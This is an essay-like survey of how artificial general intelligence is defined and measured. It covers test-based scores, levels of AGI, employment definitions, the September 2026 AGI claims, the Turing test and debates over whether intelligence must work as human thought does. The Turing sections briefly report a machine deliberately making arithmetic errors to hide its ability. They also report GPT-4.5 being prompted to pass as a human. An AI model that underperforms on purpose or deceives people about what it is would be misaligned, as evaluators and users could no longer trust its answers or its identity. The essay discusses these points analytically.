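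An estimate of how well a system does on one mix of tasks cannot support a claim about a different mix. A system might succeed on nearly all the well-posed data analyses it is given and fail when half the work is deciding which question is worth asking. Anyone who claims the system is general enough to be a research colleague has to say which kinds of research problem they mean, how often each arises, what counts as success, and how much time and computing the system may use.

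## Definitions that use human ability as the measure

Legg and Hutter's formula requires a choice of description language, and Majumdar's requires a choice of tasks. Many researchers base these choices on humans. Nearly everyone accepts that humans have general intelligence, so the things humans can do make a reasonable list of tasks, and how well humans do them makes a reasonable pass mark. People can also take the same tests as machines, so researchers can make the comparison in practice.

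A definition of AGI can use human ability as its measure without requiring machines to work the way humans do. Similarly, the Celsius scale was originally based on the freezing and boiling points of water, but people use it to measure the temperature of molten iron. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, argue that any definition of AGI should focus on capabilities, not processes. They infer that an AGI need not be conscious, or think or understand as humans do. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also do not specify how an AGI must work. They expect that some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines, and that machines will probably have cognitive processes that humans lack.

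Definitions based on human ability give no credit for useful abilities outside the human range, such as echolocation. This omission matters little if the question is whether a machine has reached a level that people already agree to call general. Deciding how to measure human ability is a harder problem.

### A score built from intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving many people many tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at repeating digits backwards also tend to be good at keeping several instructions in mind, both tests may draw on one ability,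 working memory. The theory puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as working memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

One version of the theory lists sixteen broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six that are physical or sensory, such as smell and touch, and build ten domains from the rest. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

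| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
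| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a novel draft seen yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that does not fold into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
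| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain is divided into parts that are scored separately. GPT-5, for example, lost three points in on-the-spot reasoning because it got half the marks for induction (finding the rule behind some examples) and none for adaptation (working out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong" after each attempt).

In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there appear to be no published scores for 2026 models. Anyone can grade a system by hand from the task descriptions, but two graders may disagree. Burnell and colleagues also criticize existing measures of this kind for lacking solid comparisons with human performance.

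The ten equal weights are a choice too, as Hendrycks and colleagues admit. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists developed CHC theory independently of any debate about AI, but researchers with an interest in AI chose how to adapt and weight the tests. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half the total weight to sensing and movement. A disembodied system that reasoned perfectly could score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale but only 50% on this one.

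Borrowing a theory of human differences carries a further risk, because its broad abilities describe how scores go together in people, and machines may not show the same pattern. A person with GPT-5's general knowledge must have been able to store new memories, at least while acquiring it. GPT-5 scored 9% out of a possible 10% for knowledge and 0% for storing new memories, because it had already acquired its knowledge in training. An examiner used to testing people could easily take success on one test as a sign of another ability that the machine lacks.

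Hendrycks and colleagues try to guard against this, which makes their definition less neutral about mechanism. They want to know whether a system has the underlying abilities that humans have, and they call ways of compensating for a missing ability "capability contortions". For example, people load an entire codebase into a model's context window, the text it can take in at once, because the model can't remember the codebase from the day before. People also attach a search engine because the model invents facts.

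Part of their complaint is about results. Filling a context window takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it can't handle tasks that depend on days or weeks of accumulated experience. A test lasting several weeks would expose that weakness without assuming anything about how memory ought to work. But if a system passed such a test by keeping excellent files, denying it credit would mean requiring a human-like process, which is a different claim and needs its own argument.

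### What an average hides

A system with full marks in eight domains and zero in the other two scores 80% overall, whichever two they are. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. They recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the overall score.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes stricter ways of combining the scores. He uses a family of means with one adjustable setting, p:

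M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in n domains. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. A single zero makes that product zero, so the system that averaged 80% would score 0%. As p goes towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

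Fourati starts from a score of 58% for GPT-5, one point more than the published total. He reports 50% at p = 0.5, 16% for the geometric mean and zero at p = −1. Averaging over the range from −1 to 1 gives GPT-5 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4. He recommends this average as the headline figure.

GPT-5's 16% is an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. The model scores zero for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and his result fits a replacement of one millionth of full marks. The size of that number isn't based on anything about GPT-5, but it changes the result. The same profile would give about 31% with one thousandth and about 8% with one billionth.

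Strict means are also very sensitive to small improvements in the lowest scores. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from zero to 30% of full marks and nothing else changed, its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54%. Fourati thinks even a little memory is that valuable, because weak memory holds back everything else, and he may be right. He adds that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's score on a difficult puzzle benchmark, but that benchmark tests only one kind of reasoning, so it can't show how to combine ten abilities.

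A more serious objection is that a strict mean, such as the geometric mean, can give a score of zero to a person who clearly has general intelligence. A deaf mathematician, for example, might get that score because she scored zero for auditory processing. Strict means are suitable only if every domain is indispensable, which isn't true of humans. The ordinary average doesn't fit humans either, because it allows strength in any domain to make up for weakness in any other. Whether a weakness is disqualifying depends on what the system is for. Being unable to remember last week's results would severely limit a research assistant, for example, while poor rhythm would not.

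It is therefore better not to reduce the scores to one number. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores each family of abilities separately, using the worst result within it, and requires the system to reach a threshold in every family. Burnell and colleagues also prefer a profile of separate scores. They list eight basic faculties (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions) and two that combine them (problem solving and social cognition). Metacognition here means knowing about and controlling one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and resisting a tempting wrong response. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but would measure it separately.

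Burnell and colleagues propose giving a system a wide range of private tests, giving the same tests to a large sample of people under the same conditions, and reporting for each faculty the percentage of people the system beats. This is still a plan, and the profiles in their paper are of hypothetical systems. They also say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

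### A grid of levels

*Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, treats AGI as a series of stages. It classifies systems by their level of performance and by whether they are narrow or general. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper classifies a grammar checker as Expert but narrow. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues classified ChatGPT as Emerging AGI because it was Competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks.

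The grid makes some disagreements about AGI easier to see. Agüera y Arcas's claim that language models are already AGI fits the Emerging level, while Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's definition, which concerns replacing human labour, three levels higher, at Virtuoso. Two people using these different standards could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree on whether to call it AGI.

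To reach a level, a system must perform as required on "most" cognitive tasks. This has much the same problem as an average, because a system could be Competent at six kinds of task in ten and useless at the other four. Morris and colleagues exclude some of these cases by saying that an AGI must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to having only two categories of generality and propose five grades. The extra grades make systems easier to compare, since most interesting ones are more general than a grammar checker and less general than a person.

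Autonomy has a separate scale, and its top level is a fully autonomous "AI as an Agent". Import AI (2023) noted that the largest risks appear at this level. It makes sense to rate autonomy separately from ability because people can use the same capable system as a tool that waits for instructions or leave it to work alone.

### Jobs, profits and laws

Another approach compares machines with people at paid work. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", in which a machine has to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs it can do acceptably. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

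Neither definition depends on how a system works, and both use tasks that people demonstrably care about. Morris and colleagues object that some activities associated with intelligence have no clear market value, and that a capable system may earn nothing for legal or social reasons. They would ask whether a system *could* do the work. The list of valuable work also changes as machines improve. Offices once employed people to do arithmetic all day, but that work stopped being a large part of the economy when calculators made it cheap. A system that does most of the work that was valuable in 2018 might therefore fall short of the same definition today.

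OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, described in an opinion article on the Argentine news site Infobae, tries to measure such work. Professionals from 44 occupations and an AI complete the same tasks, and judges compare the results without knowing which is which. The AI's share of wins and ties rose from 12.4% for GPT-4o to 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, and OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in December 2025. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that runs its own version, had switched the reference point for its scale from the human professional to an AI model. These results are strong, but the tasks are complete and well specified, so GDPval doesn't test the ability to find out what needs doing, which most jobs also require.

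Companies writing contracts tend to prefer criteria that accountants can measure. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They point out that the iPhone has made billions without being generally intelligent. A profit threshold might settle a dispute between two companies, but it does not measure intelligence.

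US law defines AI without reference to human ability, although its vocabulary now suggests a comparison with humans. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". For now the new term keeps the old statutory meaning, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. This arguably includes an email spam filter. In AI research, superintelligence usually means a system vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks, as in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025).

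The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new federal definition. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the order does not say whether the proposal will become public, and that only Congress can change the statute. No draft appears to have come out by the late-November deadline. The argument over the word itself has continued. The governor of California told his state's agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably need a formal process and could face a free-speech challenge.

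If Congress adopted a threshold based on human ability, courts would have to decide which humans and which tasks it meant. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends avoiding this by basing policy on specific dangerous capabilities: cyberattacks, virology and autonomous AI research. It calls the term AGI "not very useful". Seven months later, Hendrycks, one of its authors, published a definition of AGI. The two are compatible, because a regulator worried about engineered viruses doesn't need to know whether the system can also follow a film.

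### The claims of September 2026

When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". He also said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, then said that "AGI has arrived." A week after the launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with tests researchers had proposed over the years. The society noted that neither man had given a definition, test or threshold.

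Astra's results vary considerably by type of task. OpenAI reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (a set of very difficult mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It also did very well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, whose organisers said this was not proof of AGI.

Benchmark scores cannot replace many of the proposed tests. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee, so it would test a robot as much as Astra. In the robot student test, a machine enrols at a university, takes the same classes as other students and earns a degree. Nobody could have completed that test with a system one week old. Passing the final exams in an afternoon would not be equivalent, because years of study also test whether a student remembers and builds on earlier material. For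 the Turing test, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models.

The society also separates what Astra has done from what OpenAI's systems have done together. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped formalise and check it. Generality is a property of a single system, so the proof is not evidence that Astra is general.

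Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI claims, answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks he had earlier set out with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Many people can do some of the tasks, such as following a new film or learning a new video game. Three others are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. A system that did the other seven tasks would still need at least one of these three to pass.

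Very few humans have ever done any of the three, so the bar combines breadth with a level of achievement that breadth does not require. Failing it would not show that Astra lacks general intelligence, since nearly all humans would fail it too. Passing it would still be impressive, and it may be the more relevant bar for someone who hopes that AI will make discoveries. Brockman's and Huang's claims are too vague to check against this bar or any other.

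### Which human, and with which tools

The standard in these definitions ranges from the ability of an average adult to a level above any living expert. Burnell and colleagues would test a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Hendrycks and colleagues use an educated adult who has mastered everything on their list, so many real graduates would score less than 100%. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves "full" AGI for a system that can do roughly all human intellectual tasks autonomously at or beyond expert level. One definition surveyed in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires an AGI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

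The choice of comparison group affects the verdict even when the percentile stays the same. Most adults know no Finnish, so a system can match the median adult at translating Finnish into English without knowing a word of it. Morris and colleagues compare systems only with people who have the relevant skill, so their Competent system has to be as good as the median translator. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) equates Competent AGI with the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which omits the word "skilled" and makes the standard much easier to meet on tasks like this one. No individual could meet the skilled standard across most cognitive tasks, because no one is as good as the median translator, accountant, chemist and programmer in all four fields.

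Several modest requirements also make a demanding one when combined. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties. If the faculties varied independently, about one person in a thousand would do this (a half multiplied by itself ten times). People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, only one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. The test is useful as a measure of level, but because most people would fail it, and people are the accepted examples of general intelligence, a failure in one or two faculties is weak evidence against generality.

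A person's abilities also depend on the tools they have. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools, because people will use it that way and outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They admit that, oddly, a model then counts as more intelligent when someone builds it a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent on being handed a calculator. They also want people and machines to have the same access to external tools during a test. This is the right comparison for a research colleague, since scientists work with search engines, software and notes.

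Equal access does not make the comparison entirely fair. An engineer can spend months building knowledge of one benchmark's tasks into a harness, while the human participants get only the instructions and a few examples. Chollet wanted to discount skill that comes from this kind of built-in knowledge. Testing the system with the harness it will have in the laboratory, on problems the harness's builders have not seen, would remove much of the advantage.

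## The case that general intelligence need not work as human thought does

The argument that a machine could be generally intelligent without working as human thought does goes back to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out much of the theory of computing. The argument matters even if a definition of AGI leaves the machine's inner workings open, because someone can accept that definition and still suspect that only a human-like process could meet it in practice.

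### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. In his first version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version now known as the Turing test, a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell them apart.

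Turing anticipated the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but lose the imitation game because what it does is "very different from what a man does". A man pretending to be a machine would likewise do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Turing considered this a very strong objection, but replied that it need not trouble us if somebody does build a machine that plays well.

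On this view, passing the test is sufficient evidence of thought, but thought doesn't require passing. Similarly, a medical degree is good evidence that somebody knows anatomy, but a sculptor may know it without a degree. A machine that fails the test may be unintelligent, or it may be intelligent but not behave like a human.

To pass as human in Turing's imitation game, a machine that is better than people at something has to hide it. In one of his sample exchanges, the player is asked to add 34957 to 70764, waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error, but later in the paper he explains that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because accuracy would expose it.

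### The 2025 result

In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling a machine from a person after five minutes of questioning. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test with 284 students and paid online participants. In each five-minute round, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system simultaneously, then chose which seemed human. When Jones and Bergen instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to behave like an introverted nineteen-year-old who uses slang and writes very short replies, interrogators chose it over the real person 73% of the time. When they gave it some background information and told it only to convince the interrogator that it was human, interrogators chose it 36% of the time. They were therefore right 64% of the time, which is within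 Turing's 70% limit, though about 25 years later than he predicted.

The drop from 73% to 36% supports the objection that Turing took seriously. The model was the same in both cases, and the main difference was a set of instructions about personality and style, including one not to show extensive knowledge of the world. Advice on chatting like a teenager doesn't make a model more intelligent, so failing the test without that advice doesn't show a lack of intelligence. Even ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picks out keywords and returns stock replies, won 23% of its rounds, slightly more than the 21% that GPT-4o, a capable language model, won without a persona.

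Passing is also weaker evidence than Turing hoped, at least in a test this short. The median conversation had eight messages. Most interrogators made small talk, and only about 12% asked questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Jones and Bergen say the test measures humanlikeness and does not directly measure intelligence. If an interrogator judges by tone, a model with the right tone can beat a person who sounds stiff. Jones and Bergen therefore can't rule out superficial tricks as the full explanation by arguing that the model had to seem more human than an actual person each time.

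Turing had a more searching conversation in mind, like an oral examination that can reveal whether a student understands something or has only memorised it. His imagined examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", hears that it would not scan, and then suggests "a winter's day", which would. A machine that answered such questions well for an hour would provide much better evidence than one that made convincing small talk.

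### Many ways to do the same thing

Turing also argued that a computer's physical material is unimportant. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design that was never completed, would have used wheels and cards. With enough storage and time, it could still have run any program that an electronic computer can. Brains and modern computers both use electricity, but Turing thought this similarity was superficial and recommended looking for "mathematical analogies of function" instead.

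Philosophers call the general version of this idea multiple realisability, meaning that different physical systems can have the same mental state or ability. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it became prominent as an argument against a 1950s theory that sensations are brain processes in the way that water is H₂O. In 1967 Hilary Putnam pointed to the many kinds of animals that seem able to feel pain, including humans, birds, reptiles and octopuses. He argued, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, that the theory requires all these animals to share some physical-chemical state that is present exactly when they are in pain. Their nervous systems differ so much that this seems unlikely. It is more plausible that they share a state with a certain role, such as being a response to injury that makes the animal protect itself.

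The neuroscientist David Marr later distinguished three levels for describing a system: what it computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Turing's sum has one correct answer. Adding the columns from the right and carrying gives that answer, and so does rounding 34957 up to 35000, adding to get 105764, and subtracting 43. An electronic chip or a child with a pencil could follow either procedure.

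Putnam's animals mainly show variety at the physical level. That isn't enough for the claim about AGI, because a chip that followed a person's procedure exactly would still think as people do. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) gives an example in which the procedures differ. Block imagines Martians who behave just as we do, read our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that the Martians process information differently. For instance, one way to draw conclusions from English sentences is to apply rules of inference to them directly. Another is to translate them first into an artificial language that displays their logical form, which makes the rules simpler but adds the work of translating. If humans and Martians differed in many such ways, Block says, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent.

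The argument for AGI then runs as follows:

1. General intelligence is an ability, and an ability consists in what a system can do and under what conditions.
2. For most abilities, more than one procedure will produce the ability, and more than one kind of physical system can carry out each procedure.
3. General intelligence is not an exception.
4. So a machine could be generally intelligent while working differently from a human mind.

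Someone who uses "intelligence" to mean thinking as humans do will reject the first premise, but that dispute is largely about a word. The argument depends mainly on the third premise. Many procedures can add, but adding is a narrow task, and fewer procedures may work as the range of tasks grows, just as fewer kinds of boat can cross an ocean than a pond. If very few procedures could cope with the full range of problems that people handle, they might all have to resemble ours in important ways. Block's Martians do not rule this out, because he simply stipulates that their different procedures work. But anyone who claims that general intelligence must work as human thought does would need to identify something that human thought contributes and no other process could.

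Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that such a machine could exist. Aeroplanes prove that flight does not require flapping wings, but not that any particular machine will fly. *Beyond the Imitation Game*, a post about a paper in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, rejects human intelligence as the scale for measuring AGI. It also denies that today's language models have general intelligence, because they stop learning after training and cannot explore their surroundings and adapt.

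### Anthropocentric bias

Experiments that test whether a machine has an ability can go wrong when the machine works in an unfamiliar way. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, address this problem by distinguishing performance from competence, which they define as the computational capacity to succeed at a task under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers are quick to suspect that a language model has succeeded without competence, like a student who cheats, but seldom consider that it may have failed despite competence, like a knowledgeable student who panics.

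One resulting error, which they call "auxiliary oversight", is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of the ability being tested, when something else may have caused it. One of their cases concerns sentences with clauses inside other clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty" (an invented example). To get the verbs right, one has to match "are" with "keys" and "holds" with "man", ignoring the nouns in between. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues reported that people were better than language models at difficult sentences of this kind. Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The original experiment had therefore partly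 measured whether the people and the models knew what the task was.

Other obstacles come from how the model runs. A model may fail when it has to answer immediately but succeed when it can write out intermediate steps. Interference inside the network can also hide an ability. In one experiment, a small network learned a general procedure for a type of addition, but answers it had memorised earlier kept causing errors on new sums until further training removed that memorisation.

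This reasoning could be used to excuse almost any failure, so Millière and Rathkopf set conditions. An obstacle counts as auxiliary only if it really lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. The second condition can be hard to apply. Language models did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" but worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models could not do reliably without tools. If counting is separate from analogy, the failures are weak evidence about analogy. They still matter to people who want help with unfamiliar material, because they can't use an ability until someone finds out how to elicit it.

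The other error is "mechanistic chauvinism", dismissing a success as not general because the machine did not use a human strategy. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate it with addition, and two hypothetical machines make the point more concrete. The first stores the answer to every sum of two whole numbers below 100,000. It needs ten billion entries and cannot add numbers with six or more digits. The second stores each number as its remainders after division by 7, 9 and 11, so 34 becomes 6, 7, 1 and 29 becomes 1, 2, 7. To add them, it adds each pair of remainders, divides each sum by the same divisor and keeps the remainder, which gives 0, 0, 8. The only whole number below 693 with those remainders is 63, the right answer.

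This method works for every sum in its range, and suitable extra divisors can extend that range to any size, even though the method involves no carrying and isn't how schools teach children to add. The second machine is therefore competent at addition and the first is not, although neither resembles a person. Claude's rule in the middle-cell puzzle fails on new cases whoever uses it, so by the same standard, rejecting it isn't chauvinism.

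As a remedy, Millière and Rathkopf propose combining carefully matched behavioural experiments with studies of the model's internal workings. Researchers would begin by looking for human abilities, since those are the ones they know, and revise their list as they learn how the machine works. They would define these abilities without reference to physical make-up, because if "reasoning" required nerve cells by definition, no experiment could show that a computer reasons. One risk of looking inside is that researchers may find a pattern in a network that resembles a human process but contributes little to what the network does.

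### The argument that AGI already exists

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, go further and claim that some present machines are generally intelligent. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They argue by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. As quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that we infer other people's understanding "from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", without looking inside their heads, and they think we should treat machines the same way.

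They cite GPT-4.5's score of 73% in the Turing test, but that result belongs to the lowest of their three tiers of evidence and does little to show generality. Their second tier is stronger evidence because it includes things that a system that could only imitate a teenager would not manage, such as gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, solutions to PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative work.

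Johnson thinks that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like design, or abilities beyond the human level. No individual person is perfect, masters everything or exceeds human ability, so requiring any of these would exclude people, whom everyone accepts as examples of general intelligence. The claim about design needs separate support, because every person has a human brain. Chen and colleagues support it with the kind of case that Block used. They say that people who communicated with an alien only by radio would call it intelligent without first asking how it thinks.

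Their replies to objections vary in strength:

- **Models invent facts.** Chen and colleagues answer that people also have false memories and cognitive biases. This shows that making errors is compatible with intelligence. One reader at Daily Nous raises a harder problem, which is that a human professor can usually say roughly where their own knowledge is thin, while a language model's errors are unpredictable.
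- **Models have no body.** The reply is that Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Will Conner, another reader, objects that Hawking had a body all his life. Conner also says that the usual reason for requiring a body is that intelligence needs feedback from an environment. The example of Hawking shows that intelligence can survive without much movement, but not that it can develop without such feedback.
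- **Models need far more data than children.** Chen and colleagues say that someone who takes ten years to master chess is as good a player as someone who takes one. This is a fair answer if intelligence means a level of ability. It fails on Chollet's definition, which makes efficient learning the thing to measure.
- **Models have no picture of the world.** The answer is that a system has a model of the world if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. This has the advantage that one can test it. But critics who think understanding involves more than correct predictions will not accept it.

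Chen and colleagues also deny that intelligence requires autonomy. Gary Marcus and several colleagues have published a rebuttal to the whole argument. *Turing cycles*, a short blog post, is milder in its criticism. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities and answers the question in Chen and colleagues' title with yes in one sense and no in another. GPT-5's uneven scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains fit this description.

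The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing at Daily Nous, objects to the inference itself. He argues that an inference to the best explanation should use everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that many people have been making convincing imitations. Likewise, we know that engineers built language models and trained them on human writing. Maudlin concludes that it is not bias to demand more evidence from a machine than from a person who behaves the same way.

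Maudlin is right that a correct answer is weaker evidence if the student may have seen it beforehand, and language models have been trained on a great deal of text. The sensible response is to use new problems and study how the machine solves them, as Millière and Rathkopf recommend. But Maudlin also claims that we credit others with intelligence only when we think they produce their behaviour in "appropriately similar ways" to us. He supports this with a famous example that Block worked out in detail.

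### Block's lookup table

Block's example is a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test. Only finitely many conversations can fit into an hour of typing. A large team of programmers lists every one in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by deciding what a particular person would say. After each remark from the interrogator, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far, picks one at random, and prints its next line. Its replies are always sensible, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of anything clever it says.

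Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. His games look brilliant but are no evidence that he can play. Block infers that whether a system is intelligent depends on the process that produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. Legg and Hutter, who care only about results, would not accept this. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but claims that its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows this.

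Even if Block is right, his conclusion does not support the idea that only human processes qualify, as he says himself. Copying disqualifies an exam answer, but that does not mean there is only one legitimate way to solve the problem. Block's view requires only that at least one kind of process be disqualified as a source of intelligent behaviour, so he can reject the lookup table and still accept the Martians. Maudlin needs the stronger claim that a process must resemble ours to count, which the lookup table does not establish.

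The size of the table limits what the example shows about real machines. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words. There would then be (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 such sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. This is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity for sensible conversation, since a definition has to hold in every possible case. It is a much weaker objection to treating sensible conversation as evidence of intelligence. A real machine that answers a long series of unforeseen questions well cannot be using a complete table of conversations, because nobody could have built one.

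Block suggests that a smaller trick, a limited stock of prepared conversations combined with techniques like ELIZA's, might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things. That is a good reason to distrust short tests. Maudlin goes further and says that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

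Block suggests that an intelligent process must have a certain "richness" that his machine lacks. This may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits that he cannot say much more. His verdicts also become less convincing as the machines become less like a table. He thinks that a computer calculating the movement of every particle in a person's body would not be intelligent either, even if it controlled a robot that behaved exactly as the person would. But unlike the table, this computer could answer questions that nobody had foreseen, and its calculations would include the person's thought processes. Many people would hesitate to say that it was no more intelligent than a toaster. A language model also produces replies that no programmer wrote, so comparing it to the table does not settle whether it is intelligent. That depends partly on how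 much of its success comes from general procedures rather than memorised material.

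## The case that general intelligence needs human or biological processes

People who think general intelligence needs human or biological processes make several claims that are easy to confuse. Some say that today's models lack human judgement, and others that flexible thought requires certain kinds of knowledge. Still others say that intelligence needs a body and a society, or that only living things can understand or act. These claims need different evidence, and some of them allow for a generally intelligent machine that works quite unlike a person.

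Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, call intelligence "human-like" if it uses processes comparable to ours and "human-level" if it achieves as much as ours, and they treat the two as logically independent. They still want researchers to aim for human-like intelligence, mainly because a definition based only on performance gives engineers no guidance about what to build. This is a good reason to study human cognition, but it isn't evidence that other approaches would fail.

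Subasioglu and Subasioglu call the alternative "mimicry", by which they mean showing the outward signs of an ability without "the mechanism the capacity is ordinarily taken to require". If people ordinarily took addition to require carrying, a machine that adds by remainders would only be mimicking addition, even though it gets the sums right. They accept that a mimic could be more useful than a system with the usual mechanism.

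### Equal answers, unequal judgement

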